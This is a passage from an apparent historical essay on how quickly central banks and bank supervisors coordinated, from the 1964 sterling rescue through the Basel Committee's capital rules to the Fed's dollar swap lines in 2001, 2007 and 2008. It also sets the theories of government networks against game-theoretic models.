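Cromer and Coombs spent Wednesday telephoning the other central banks. Coombs knew what his counterparts feared, because the heads of the European foreign departments had told him at the November meeting in Basel that an attack on sterling could spread to the dollar. He used the same argument to persuade the FOMC to lend more. At about two o'clock in New York, seven in the evening in London, the Fed and the US Treasury announced that eleven countries and the BIS were making $3 billion available. The text is in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Money and Bond Markets In November* (1964). Fewer than 21 hours had passed since the meeting in Downing Street. (Sahasrabuddhe puts the announcement on the 24th, but the American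 statement and Callaghan's own to Parliament both place it on the 25th.)

Some of the $3 billion was existing credit, and some came from outside the central banks. The Fed raised its line from $500 million to $750 million, and the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency, added $250 million. Schenk puts the American share at $1 billion, which seems to include the $500 million Fed line that Britain had had since May 1963. Her figures for all the lenders add up to only $2.53 billion. The lenders handed over no money that Wednesday. Callaghan told Parliament in December that this was "not a loan, but a series of facilities on which we can draw" (Hansard, 1964). Britain used the $1 billion from its IMF standby to repay its earlier credits, which made the old lines available again.

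The lenders attached no conditions, so Cromer had either misjudged them or used them to press for cuts he wanted himself. Wilson, as prime minister, deserves some of the credit for what looks like the technocrats' success, because Cromer was holding the network back until Wilson made his threat.

The response took fourteen days, counting from the budget. It took three months if, as Naef argues, there was a single long crisis that began in late August, when the pound fell to a three-year low. The last stage was very quick. In 1931, a similar number of lenders had needed twenty days to provide Austria with $14 million. The existing credit lines help to explain the difference, since the Fed only had to change the limit on a contract it already had. But the lenders of 1964 also had far more at stake, and the United States acted as the kind of rich leading lender that was missing in 1931.

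### Central banks that answered to ministers

Legal independence can't have been necessary for this speed. By Sahasrabuddhe's account, only the Fed (in 1951) and the Bundesbank (in 1957) had regained their independence by 1964. Most of the eleven lenders were therefore subordinate to a finance ministry, yet they agreed within a day.

One reason is that ministers left much foreign exchange business to specialists. Another is that ministers could give their approval quickly. Schenk notes that central bankers did consult their treasury ministers, and the US Treasury put its name to the announcement of 25 November. Independence did not always make the Fed faster. Its FOMC found the first swap lines "very new and radical", and Coombs had to win it over. When he wanted to start selling German marks for future delivery in 1961, the New York Fed lacked the power to do it alone, and the Treasury authorised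 him. The central banks needed ministers not to object, and in November 1964 nearly every minister concerned feared the same thing.

That agreement did not last. In July 1965 Callaghan remarked that the economy needed no new measures, and another run began. Cromer and William McChesney Martin, the Fed's chairman, who trusted each other, worked out a plan in August. But the central bankers quarrelled when they met in Basel in September. France dropped out and others cut their shares, partly because the British government had interfered with the plan. The $925 million package came on 10 September, 57 days after Callaghan's remark. The lines, the meetings and most of the people were the same as in 1964, but the lenders had lost patience. Standing lines were fast only up to their limits, because raising a limit meant asking all the lenders again.

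### Time bought, and the devaluation of 1967

The day after the 1964 rescue, Callaghan had told Parliament that the value of the credits was that "they give time", according to Hansard. Historians disagree about how well Britain used that time. Newton defends the government, noting that the current account was in surplus by 1966. He blames the next crisis mainly on the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the closure of the Suez Canal, dock strikes and higher American interest rates. In *Sterling in crisis*, Bordo, MacDonald and Oliver (2009) test whether markets believed in the $2.80 rate. They find that markets often had good reason not to, and blame loose monetary and fiscal policy for much of the pressure on the pound. Naef adds that cheap dollars let ministers put off hard decisions.

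Britain's debt to the Fed partly fits each view. It fell in 1966, as expected if the trouble was temporary, then tripled in 1967. By November of that year the Bank had used almost $2 billion of short-term credit. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 November, officials discussed another rescue in Washington and Basel at the same time, Coombs told the FOMC two days later (Federal Reserve, 1967). The US Treasury suggested building it around $1.4 billion from the IMF. The European central banks would not offer more short-term credit, and the IMF's terms were intrusive. On 16 November the cabinet agreed to devalue, and on the 18th Wilson announced a new rate of $2.40.

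The credits were meant to stop panics, and in 1964 they did. But they could not make British exports cheaper or get British governments to spend less, and each success made it easier to put off fixing those problems. The speed of the lending had little to do with whether anyone was fixing them.

### Dollars for banks abroad, and the end of the network

Central banks also used the lines to supply dollars to commercial banks, which was closer to how they would use them in 2007. Banks in Europe had built up a large business in dollar deposits, known as the Eurodollar market, and dollars there became scarce at the end of each year. In November 1966 Bridge warned his colleagues in Basel that December would be tighter than any "in living memory". The BIS drew $200 million from the Fed on a separate swap line, added money from other sources and placed about $370 million with commercial banks. Together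 with the Swiss and other central banks, it supplied some $800 million. There were five such operations between 1966 and 1968, including one during the war of June 1967. Schenk reports that interest rates in the market eased after them.

They ended because the Fed's interests changed. In 1969 it was trying to make money scarcer at home, and cheap dollars in Europe would have worked against that. The other lines survived until the dollar itself was in danger. In early August 1971 several European central banks asked the Fed to draw on its lines to protect them against a fall in the dollar. On 15 August President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Later that year he ruled out further drawings of dollars on the swap lines, so central banks could no longer telephone New York and expect the money the next day.

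## 1974 to 2009: slow common rules, and the theory of government networks

After the main currencies began to float in 1973, commercial banks started betting on exchange rates, and some lost money. George Blunden of the Bank of England, in *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977), blamed the losses on weak control by managers and a shortage of dealers with experience of floating rates.

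On 26 June 1974, at the end of the German working day, the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currencies. It was still morning in New York, and banks that had already paid Herstatt in marks never received the dollars they were owed. According to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*, the failure brought international dollar clearing in New York to a halt. Bank Underground's *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (2015) recounts how Charles Coombs, who had built the Fed's swap network, explained the New York banks' reaction to other central bankers at the BIS in early July.

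So the regular meetings in Basel spread the news within two weeks, but a joint response took much longer. The governors of the Group of Ten decided in December to set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and it first met in February 1975, more than seven months after Herstatt closed.

### The warning system that nobody wanted to run

The governors asked for two experts from each country, one on bank supervision and one on foreign exchange. They instructed the Committee to give "particular attention to the need for an early warning system", the only specific task they set. Goodhart (2011) prints the instructions in *External and foreign exchange issues*, a chapter of his history of the Committee. The Committee discussed the task at all five of its meetings in 1975, and the members soon found that they were unwilling to do it.

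Blunden, the first chair, gave the reasons in his 1977 talk. An international body that collected reports on all international banking would duplicate the work of national supervisors. In many countries the law would not allow it. It would also be hard to run, because national banking systems had so little in common. Britain had fewer than ten large deposit banks, while the United States had 14,000. Blunden also objected on political grounds. He called supervision "a jealously guarded national prerogative" and thought that no government would put it under an international authority in the foreseeable future.

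The practical objections were real, but they can't be the whole explanation. By the time of the talk, the BIS and the central banks had pooled statistics on lending to each borrowing country, so the members could evidently share figures that did not identify a weak bank. A warning about a particular bank is more awkward, because somebody then has to decide whether to rescue it. Schenk thinks the main obstacle was that nobody could settle who should be lender of last resort to banks that worked across borders in dollars. Blunden told his audience that the governors had already given each central bank this duty towards its own country's banks. The governors were vaguer in their public statement of September 1974. They rejected detailed rules for emergency lending as impractical, and added that the means existed and that central banks would use them if necessary.

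The members could not agree on how to refuse, so Blunden sent the governors his own reply. It proposed that supervisors keep watching their own banks, and that the Committee help the supervisors learn from each other and exchange confidential information.

He had a sensible case for this, because the first signs of trouble at a bank often come from market rumours or from something another bank has told its supervisor in confidence. An official can't put a rumour in a formal report, and secrecy laws stopped some members from passing on anything. But those who were free to talk would do so more readily if they knew the listener well and trusted him to treat the information as unconfirmed. Supervisors in different countries had hardly met before the 1970s.

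As evidence that this worked, Blunden cited the collapse in 1976 of a small group of banks around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud. He said supervisors in four countries dealt with it "expeditiously and smoothly" thanks to relationships they had formed in Basel. He was describing his own committee's success and gave no dates, and the banks were small enough that the markets hardly noticed. Still, the example is plausible and fits what one would expect regular meetings to achieve. Officials heard early, knew whom to telephone, and each used powers he already had.

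In 1975 the Committee also set out which country should supervise a bank's offices abroad, in principles that bankers came to call the Concordat. The host country, where the office was located, would take the lead on a branch's liquidity, meaning its ability to pay debts as they fell due. The parent bank's home country would monitor the branch's solvency, since a branch has no capital separate from its parent's. The host country would also have the main responsibility for subsidiaries, which are separate companies.

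The Concordat divided the work of supervision, but its drafters expressly avoided naming the country that should lend to a failing bank or compensate its depositors (Verdier 2013, *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*). When Banco Ambrosiano of Milan collapsed in 1982, the Italian authorities refused to cover the debts of its Luxembourg subsidiary. The Committee revised the Concordat the following year but again did not specify who should pay.

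### Five years, eight years and still counting

In the 1980s the Committee took on the much harder job of writing a common rule on bank capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that the bank does not have to repay, mostly its shareholders' money, so it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The 1988 agreement, later known as Basel I, required a bank to have capital worth at least 8 per cent of its assets, with each asset weighted for risk. Loans of $100 million to companies counted in full and required $8 million of capital. The same amount in home mortgages counted at half and required $4 million, and loans to the governments of rich countries required none.

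Capital rules need international agreement because they affect competition. Debt crises in Latin America had left many American and British banks with too little capital. Their regulators wanted to require more, but feared that foreign banks under laxer rules would take business from them. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a common standard, then pressed other countries to join.

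Most of the dates in the table come from BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*.

| Rules | First proposal | Agreement | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | December 1987 | July 1988 (7 months) | By the end of 1992 (5 years after the proposal) |
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 (5 years) | Mostly 2007 and 2008 (about 8 years) |
| Basel III, first part | December 2009 | December 2010 (1 year) | In stages, 2013 to 2019 (3 to 9 years) |
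| Basel III, final part | December 2014 | December 2017 (3 years) | Incomplete in 2026 |

The seven months for Basel I understate how long agreement took. Mexico had stopped paying its foreign debts in 1982, so regulators had known about the problem for five years before they published a proposal. By then, regulators from the two largest financial centres had done much of the bargaining. Some of the remaining disputes were settled with concessions, such as letting Japanese banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards the capital requirement.

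Basel II shows how slowly the Committee worked when no crisis was pressing. The Committee wanted capital requirements to follow risk more closely, and it let large banks use their own models to measure that risk. The BIS describes almost six years of intensive preparation, including consultation with banks, supervisors and outside observers. American regulators issued their final version in December 2007, four months after the financial crisis began.

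After that crisis the officials worked much faster, partly because heads of government set them a deadline. In September 2009 the G20 leaders called for new capital rules by the end of 2010. The Committee published proposals that December. Its parent body of governors and chief supervisors announced higher minimum requirements in September 2010, the G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul in November, and the Committee issued the text in December. Basel II had taken five times as long to agree. The crisis had also weakened the banks' power to object, so the deadline wasn't the only reason for the speed, but the episode doesn't fit well with the usual claim that technocrats coordinate faster than heads of government. To reach agreement that quickly, the officials gave banks until 2019 to comply.

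Countries have been slower to apply the final part of Basel III, which, among other things, limits how far banks can use their own models to reduce their capital requirements. The Committee set a start date of 2022, then moved it to 2023 because of the pandemic. The European Union began to apply most of it in January 2025, and Britain postponed its start to January 2027. American regulators published their first proposal only in July 2023, and large banks fought it. In 2026, nine years after the agreement, many countries had still not applied the reforms in full.

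Treaties might have been no faster. Blunden remarked that the European Community was finding it slow and difficult to harmonise banking law, even though its Commission had some authority over the member states. But the Committee has still taken several years or more to get a capital rule from problem to application, despite having regular meetings, professional colleagues and, in most member countries since the 1990s, independent central banks.

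### Why officials ought to be quick

Political scientists began to write about direct dealings between officials of different governments at about the time the Committee first met. In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that parts of one government often deal directly with parts of another, without close control by cabinets or chief executives. They called these dealings transgovernmental relations and concluded that it was a mistake to treat each government as a single actor.

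Keohane and Nye's argument implies two ways to save time, though speed was not their main interest. Officials who settle a matter with their foreign counterparts do not have to wait for their government to form a national position and for diplomats to negotiate over it. Officials who meet often also come to regard each other as colleagues, especially if they belong to the same profession, so they need less explanation and fewer assurances from each other.

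They also described how officials form coalitions with foreigners against colleagues at home. A finance ministry that wants a budget cut, for example, might welcome foreign pressure for one. Such coalitions can slow coordination as easily as speed it up. Cromer's warnings in November 1964 that foreign lenders would want spending cuts may have been an attempt to use such pressure, and they delayed the loan.

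Peter Haas, another political scientist, focused on beliefs rather than contacts. In 1992 he edited an issue of the journal *International Organization* on what he called epistemic communities, which are networks of experts recognised as authorities on a subject. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes what, tests for deciding whether a claim is true, and a practical aim. Haas's main example in earlier work was a group of ecologists who helped bring about a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, with the support of governments otherwise on poor terms.

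When ministers do not understand a problem, they ask experts what is happening and what to do. If experts in several countries think alike, their ministers get similar advice, and the governments can arrive at the same policy with little bargaining. In a crisis, this should save officials days of arguing about the diagnosis.

However, shared beliefs only help if they favour action, and in 1931 a shared belief in the gold standard had kept the central banks' loans small. People who agree about causes may also still disagree about who should bear the cost of the remedy. In the same journal issue, Ethan Kapstein studied the making of Basel I and concluded that the central bankers involved were not an epistemic community, giving more weight to American and British power. Since 1974 supervisors have broadly agreed that banks need coordinated supervision, as The Conversation points out, but they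 have still resisted giving up national control.

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a professor of international law, argued in *The Real New World Order* (1997) that the state was not disappearing but separating into courts, regulators and ministries, each of which dealt with its counterparts abroad. She called this way of working "fast, flexible, and effective".

Slaughter argues that networks are faster partly because they need less paperwork. Two regulators who want to help each other can sign a memorandum of understanding, a statement of good faith that is not a treaty and needs no negotiation or signature by the executive or the legislature. Her other reason is that the officials who make an agreement can also carry it out. In the older model, as Slaughter (2004) explains in *A New World Order*, states act as single units that negotiate formal agreements and then implement them from the top down.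 Officials in a network, she argues, reach agreements without legal force and can put them into practice directly. This removes the gap between signing and application, at least when the officials already have the powers they need.

She expected such agreements to hold because each regulator would find it easier to enforce its own national law if the others did the same. Her later essay *The Power and Legitimacy of Government Networks* (2004) adds that officials who will meet again have a reason to keep their word, because a bad reputation would make others less willing to help them in the future.

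Basel I was one of Slaughter's main examples. It illustrates the informality of networks, since the Committee had no treaty and decided by consensus, but it is a poor example of speed for the reasons already given. Slaughter herself wrote in 1997 that judicial and regulatory networks would probably do little against a grave economic or military danger, and in 2004 that their effectiveness was "more asserted than demonstrated".

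### Slaughter's answers to her critics

Most early criticism was about democracy. Critics saw the networks as a global technocracy of unelected officials who met in secret, a charge the Fed's lending also drew after 2008. Some suspected that officials preferred informal networks because these had no voting rules or rights of representation to protect weak countries. Others worried that the networks would exclude weak countries altogether or let in well-connected companies.

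Slaughter replied that the critics were conflating different kinds of network. A network that writes common rules may well bypass a parliament, but that concern hardly applies to officials who only exchange information. This is a fair defense of Blunden's gossip, but it is weaker for Basel II, a set of common rules that let large banks use their own risk models.

In her 2004 essay she also proposed five remedies. Governments should recognise that all officials have international as well as domestic duties, so that voters could hold them to account for both. Networks should make themselves visible, for instance through shared websites. Legislators should form their own networks to monitor the regulators. Officials should bring companies, campaign groups and international organisations into wider networks around an accountable core. Each country should choose further domestic controls based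 on how serious it thinks the problem is.

These remedies would probably make networks more legitimate, but several would slow them down. A regulator who must consult companies, campaigners and a committee of legislators has less freedom to act quickly. Publicity is also awkward for confidential exchanges, such as a warning about a bank that may be in trouble. Slaughter does not discuss this trade-off in the essay. It may be manageable if officials consult widely on emergency rules in advance and account for their decisions afterwards.

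### Verdier's objection

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2009) sets aside accountability and legitimacy and asks whether networks work. He starts from the fact that regulators answer to people at home. Laws, legislatures and the industries they supervise all push them to protect national interests, whatever they think would be best for the world. Negotiations therefore remain political even when regulators replace diplomats.

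A network of regulators may even make a bargain harder to reach. If a new rule would help one country's banks and hurt another's, governments could compensate the loser with something else, such as a trade concession, but bank supervisors have none to offer. The network's members then tend either to weaken the rule until nobody objects or to accept the version the most powerful countries want.

Even after regulators agree on a common standard, each will come under pressure to go easy on its own firms. A network usually can't check whether its members keep their promises or punish those who don't. Verdier therefore expects many common standards to unravel over time.

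He tested the argument on networks in banking, securities and antitrust. They worked well when their members' interests aligned. Regulators in countries with developed markets helped each other pursue securities fraud, and competition authorities reduced delays in reviewing international mergers. But the networks did badly with offshore financial centres, some of which attract business because their rules are lax, and powerful countries had to threaten these centres through bodies such as the OECD. The most telling case is Basel I, which raised bank capital around the world in the early 1990s. Banks gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the Basel Committee could do little about it.

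### Two games

Game theory makes the objection more precise. Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, explains that Verdier sorts regulators' problems into games of pure coordination, games where players want to agree but prefer different agreements, and games where each player gains by breaking an agreement. The invented numbers below illustrate why the same officials can be quick at one task and slow at another.

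Suppose the central banks of countries A and B have decided to lend dollars to commercial banks, and announcing this will calm the markets only if both do it at the same time. Each can announce in the morning or the afternoon. In each cell, the first number is A's gain in billions of dollars and the second is B's.

| | B announces in the morning | B announces in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces in the morning** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
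| **A announces in the afternoon** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

This is a game of pure coordination. Neither bank cares which time they choose as long as they choose the same one, so a single telephone call settles the matter. Neither has a reason to bluff, and a bank that broke the agreement alone would reduce its own gain from 4 to nothing. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing course alone. This game has two, and the only risk is that the players fail to settle on the same one, which networks are good at preventing. Many technical choices are of this kind, perhaps including common methods for testing AI models, provided that no country's companies lose by them.

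Suppose the same two central banks write a common rule on capital. Having one rule would be worth $5 billion a year to each country, but giving up its own rule for the other's would cost a country's banks $4 billion a year.

| | B uses A's rule | B uses B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's rule** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's rule** | −4, −4 | 1, 5 |

Both countries still want a common rule, since even the one that gives way gains $1 billion a year, and without a rule neither gains anything. But they disagree about who should pay for it. Each would be $4 billion a year better off if the other gave way, so each has a reason to wait.

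Suppose the rule will last until ten years from now. If A gives way at once, it gains 1 a year, or 10 in all. If A holds out for a year, it gains nothing in that year. With probability *p*, B gives way in the meantime, and A then gains 5 a year for nine years, or 45. Otherwise A gives way itself and gains 9. Holding out is the better choice if

45*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10, that is, if *p* > 1/36.

So A should wait a year even if it sees only a 3 per cent chance that B will give in, and B can make the same calculation about A. Two countries that both want an agreement, with competent officials who like and trust each other, can both hold out for years. More meetings won't help much, because the delay does not come from a misunderstanding.

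A swap line avoids most of this. Its fixed exchange rate, short term and division of risk leave little to bargain over or win by holding out. In a panic, a day's delay can also destroy the gain both sides want. The two sides' interests can still conflict. The Fed, for example, stopped supporting the Eurodollar market in 1969 when cheap dollars abroad no longer suited it. But when both sides want the loan, they mainly have to settle an amount and a date.

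Keeping a promise is a separate problem from dividing the gains. Suppose A and B agree to raise their capital requirements, and each gains 3 if both comply. If A quietly lets its banks hold less capital than agreed while B complies, A's banks win business, so A gains 5 and B loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A does better by cheating whatever B does, because 5 is more than 3 and zero is more than a loss of 1. The same is true of B. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it fits what happened to Basel I in the 1990s. A swap line leaves less room for cheating because each central bank can see on the agreed day whether the other has returned its money.

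The rescues of 1931 and 1964 fit the same pattern. The Austrian credit had to wait until it was settled who would cover the Credit-Anstalt's debts, while the lenders of November 1964 shared the same fear and had little to argue about.

### In defence of networks

Ahdieh accepts that networks can't change anyone's payoffs but thinks Verdier dismisses them too soon. In the game over who pays, as in pure coordination, neither country will want to leave an agreement once it expects the other to keep to it. The difficulty is forming that expectation. Officials who constantly exchange information are well placed to help, for instance by drawing attention to one solution that everyone can recognise as the obvious choice. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that opposing armies may settle on a river as their boundary because each expects the other to expect it.

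This argument correctly explains why some agreements last without enforcement, and it might explain how the Committee arrived at a round figure like 8 per cent. But it explains little about how long the players will hold out before they settle. For Basel I, the American and British authorities in effect supplied the obvious solution by agreeing on it first and pressing the rest to follow, as Verdier would also predict. Ahdieh does not claim that networks always work when interests conflict, and he accepts that formal institutions may be crucial for some disputes.

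*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) also defends the networks, in a direct reply to Verdier. It argues that they should be compared with the alternatives. Treaties and large international organisations also fail, often because they include so many countries that they can hardly act. Coordination is valuable in itself, and specialists may notice chances for it that diplomats at a summit would miss. These are good arguments against replacing the networks with a world financial authority.

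In his 2013 article, Verdier argues that regulators turned to networks because they had no authority to make treaties, not because networks were quick. The postwar planners had expected governments to keep tight limits on private flows of money across borders, so they created no body to regulate international banking. When those flows grew in the 1970s, regulators used the informal means they had. This suited powerful countries and the financial industry, and it continued. If he is right, the number of networks is weak evidence of how well they perform. Better evidence is the absence of any agreed procedure for winding up an international bank. When one fails, each country often seizes what assets it can for its own creditors.

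The 2008 financial crisis made the networks harder to defend. The scholar who replied to Verdier conceded that the Basel Committee had been almost silent during the crisis, that the securities regulators had offered only bland speeches and promises of further study, and that the G20 had led what regulatory response there was. Academic interest soon declined. Ahdieh found that references to such networks in law journals peaked in 2010.

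The reply was about regulators, however, and did not mention the dollar credit lines that central banks had been using since December 2007. The Fed, the Bank of England and several other central banks that opened those lines were also members of the Basel Committee.

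## September 2001 to October 2008: how long it took to agree dollar credit

Supervisors in Basel took years to agree on rules for bank capital, but central banks could arrange to lend to one another much faster. They once kept credit lines ready for this, called swap lines, but Fleming and Klagge report that the Fed and its partners phased out most of them by mutual agreement in 1998, leaving only small ones with Canada and Mexico. In the next three crises, central banks had to arrange most of their dollar credit afresh, which took one day in 2001, almost four months in 2007 and three days in 2008.

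### September 2001: dollars within a day

The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged the equipment and killed many of the people that New York's financial firms relied on to settle payments. Some banks could not find borrowers for their spare cash, while others waited for payments that did not arrive. By noon the Fed had announced that its discount window, through which it lends against collateral to banks in the United States, was open. Many foreign banks kept too little collateral there to use it, according to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study of that week's swap lines.

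The officials who would normally have dealt with such a problem were away. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, was flying home from a bankers' meeting in Switzerland, and the president of the New York Fed and the Treasury secretary were abroad too. Even so, the FOMC approved a line of $50 billion for the ECB on Wednesday, raised Canada's existing line from $2 billion to $10 billion on Thursday, and gave the Bank of England a line of $30 billion on Friday. Each line was to last 30 days.

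The ECB drew $5.4 billion on Wednesday 12 September. On Thursday it drew another $14.1 billion, which brought its debt to a peak of $19.5 billion, and by the following Monday it had repaid everything. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2001) is dated 13 September, a day after the first drawing. The Federal Reserve (2001) announced the line publicly the same day, saying that the ECB would pass the dollars to the euro area's national central banks. Britain and Canada never used their lines.

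Central banks agreed dollar credit in September 2001 far more quickly than they arranged the Austrian rescue of 1931, and about as quickly as they raised $3 billion for Britain in a day of telephoning in November 1964. In 1964 they had existing credit lines to build on, but standing arrangements explain little of the speed in 2001. Canada already had a line but waited a day longer than the ECB, which had none. Earlier planning may have helped more. The *Wall Street Journal Europe* credited a "Y2K blueprint" in a headline of 18 September, meaning plans that officials had made in case computers failed at the start of 2000.

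The BIS contributed little as an institution. It tried to borrow dollars from American commercial banks to lend to European central banks, but the ECB's swap line made this unnecessary. Roger Ferguson, the Fed's vice-chairman, later recalled that the Fed had also considered depositing dollars with the BIS for it to lend, but officials found the idea too complicated.

The central banks probably moved quickly mainly because nobody had to be persuaded. Everyone could see what had happened, the shortage was likely to last only days, and no bank or central bank was to blame for it. Governments were also quick that week. The International Information Programs' *U.S., European Central Banks Will Provide Dollar Liquidity* (2001) reported on 13 September that finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven, the largest rich economies, had promised the day before to keep markets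 supplied with cash. A promise is easier to make than a loan, but they made it on the same day that the FOMC approved the ECB's line.

### August to December 2007: a plan left on the shelf

When BNP Paribas froze its funds on 9 August 2007, central banks again acted overnight, but each on its own. By the time the FOMC held a conference call on 10 August, the Bank of Japan had added ¥1 trillion, about $8.4 billion, to its own market. Bernanke told members that the call was only to inform them, according to the Federal Reserve transcript.

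European banks' shortage of dollars soon unsettled the overnight interest rate in New York. The banks looked for dollars early in their working day, which pushed the rate up when the American market opened. It fell in the afternoon, after the European banks had closed. These swings made it harder for the Fed to keep the rate at its target, which gave it a selfish reason to help.

By 18 September the Fed's staff had a detailed plan, according to the transcript of that day's FOMC meeting (Federal Reserve, 2007). The ECB would auction up to $40 billion and the Swiss National Bank up to $20 billion, alongside auctions of up to $80 billion for banks in the United States. Bernanke had discussed combining these operations with Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president. The staff's sample timetable had the first loans going out on 4 October. But Bernanke said that markets seemed to be improving, and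 promised the committee that it would not have to vote that day. The first loans were actually made eleven weeks after the date in the timetable.

The Fed's policymakers had more doubts about the domestic auctions than about the swap line. Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed thought that cheap loans would reward the riskiest banks and lead others to expect the same. He was more comfortable with the swap line because the European central banks would bear the credit risk. Thomas Hoenig of Kansas City wanted time to think about unintended consequences. William Poole of St Louis worried that leaving Britain out might raise awkward questions there.

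The Europeans hesitated for different reasons. Bernanke told the FOMC that the ECB would accept a swap only as part of a broader operation. The ECB regarded the crisis as American, and a line opened for it alone would have suggested that European banks were the ones in trouble. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, opposed this kind of emergency lending because he thought it encouraged banks to take excessive risks. Sahasrabuddhe notes that King, Trichet and Bernanke disagreed about what had caused the crisis and what to do about it.

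The FOMC took up the plan again on 6 December, after borrowing costs between banks had risen above their September peaks. The Fed told other central banks that the auctions would now be purely American, and the ECB replied that it would still like a swap line, provided the Fed went ahead with them. Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed called this "a package deal" in the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007* (2007).

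Poole asked what a swap would give the ECB that it did not already have. Nathan Sheets, a Fed economist, agreed that the euro area had about $200 billion in reserves, but thought cooperation would give the Fed earlier warning of the ECB's plans. The committee approved the $20 billion line nine to one, with Poole against. Five days later it approved $4 billion for Switzerland. Poole dissented again because of the size of the Swiss central bank's own dollar holdings, according to the Federal Reserve minutes.

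His objection was reasonable for a shortage of $24 billion. Later explanations are a better answer to it than the one Sheets gave on the day. According to the BIS, central banks hesitate to sell their less liquid reserves in a falling market because the sales can make the fall worse. Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, added in 2009 that a central bank selling American government bonds takes dollars from someone else in the market, whereas the Fed can create new ones.

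Sahasrabuddhe argues that the governors had already settled the matter between themselves, so the committees' votes were little more than a formality. The vote of 6 December fits this fairly well, since Bernanke told the committee that he had promised to get back to Trichet. But he and Trichet were discussing much the same scheme by 18 September, and 79 more days passed without a loan. Regular contact did not shorten the wait much. Paul Tucker of the Bank of England recalls a long conversation with Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice-chairman, while walking to a dinner in South Africa a few weeks before the central banks announced their measures. The conversation may have helped, but the crisis was already about three months old.

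The delay probably did some harm. Fleming and Klagge compare the interest rates that thirteen foreign and three American banks reported for three-month dollar loans. The rates were almost the same until August 2007. Foreign banks then mostly reported higher rates until December, when the gap closed after the central banks announced the swap lines and held their first auctions. The gap reopened in April 2008, as European banks bid for more dollars than the lines could supply. By September, the Fed had raised the limits to $55 billion for the ECB and $12 billion for Switzerland. Looking back, Sheets and colleagues judge that the measures considered in December 2007 were at least ten times too small.

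### September to December 2008: from $67 billion to no limit

Lehman Brothers failed on Monday 15 September 2008. The table lists the Fed's steps over the next six weeks. The September amounts come mainly from a Federal Reserve release (2008), and the combined limits before 26 September follow from its figures.

| Date in 2008 | Days after Lehman's failure | Step | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
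| 18 September | 3 | New lines for Japan ($60 billion) and Britain ($40 billion), and $10 billion for Canada; the ECB's line doubles to $110 billion and Switzerland's rises to $27 billion | $247 billion |
| 24 September | 9 | Australia and Sweden ($10 billion each), Norway and Denmark ($5 billion each) | $277 billion |
| 26 September | 11 | $10 billion more for the ECB and $3 billion more for Switzerland | $290 billion |
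| 29 September | 14 | The Fed more than doubles the total | $620 billion |
| 13–14 October | 28–29 | The Fed removes the limits for the ECB, Britain, Switzerland and Japan | None for these four |
| 28 October | 43 | New Zealand | |
| 29 October | 44 | Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore ($30 billion each) | |

The first step took three days, and lending began at once. On 18 September 2008 the ECB and the Swiss National Bank added overnight dollar loans to their longer ones, and the Bank of England began to lend dollars too. Masaaki Shirakawa, the governor of the Bank of Japan, held an extraordinary meeting in the middle of the night. He later wrote that the bank's swap line was operating within a few days and that nothing had leaked.

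As in 2001, already having a line made little difference to how soon a central bank got help. The Fed opened new lines for Japan and Britain on the same day that it enlarged those of the ECB and Switzerland. A recent precedent probably mattered more, because the contracts of December 2007 had shown how such a line worked. Sheets and colleagues report that the FOMC hardly debated the higher limits or the increase from two partners to ten, whereas it had argued at length over the first lines in December 2007 and would again over lines for emerging economies in late October. But a precedent was not enough on its own, since the Fed had one from 2001 when the crisis of 2007 began, and the FOMC still did not vote on a line until December. By the end of September 2008, the severity of the crisis also left much less to argue about. Bill Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, told the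 FOMC on the 29th that "things are breaking".

The record looks less impressive when the later steps are included. Central banks' borrowing from the Fed rose from $62 billion in mid-September to more than $330 billion by 12 October and $500 billion by the end of the month. In the week to 10 December it passed $580 billion, more than a quarter of the Fed's assets. Until 13 October the Fed kept setting limits that soon proved too low. The response took three days to produce the first new loan, but four weeks to reach the point where the main central banks could offer their commercial banks as many dollars as those banks wanted.

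The second measure is probably a better guide to how the banks fared. Fleming and Klagge find that foreign banks' extra borrowing cost barely moved when the Fed announced that it would remove the limits. It began to fall in early November, once the new auctions had supplied banks with more dollars, and settled at a low level only in late January. The central banks' announcements may have calmed people in other ways. Most of the central banks also cut interest rates together in October. The cut was front-page news, but Sahasrabuddhe judges that it had at best a modest effect on markets.

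### Whose approval the Fed needed

The Fed opened all of these lines under section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, which covers its open-market dealings, including purchases of foreign currency, so it needed neither a new law nor a minister's signature. This is the clearest case of legal independence saving time. In 2008 Edwin Truman, a former Fed official, proposed that the Fed open a swap line with the IMF, which would lend the dollars to emerging economies. The Fed never tried this, and Sheets and colleagues, of whom Truman is one, say that, unlike the other lines, it would have required explicit authorisation from Congress.

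Under rules the FOMC had reaffirmed in January 2001, the New York Fed needed the committee's approval for any new or enlarged line. Getting it might have taken weeks, because the committee's members work in cities across the country and normally meet about every six weeks. Conference calls cut this to hours. The call on 6 December 2007 began at 3:45 in the afternoon and ended with the vote.

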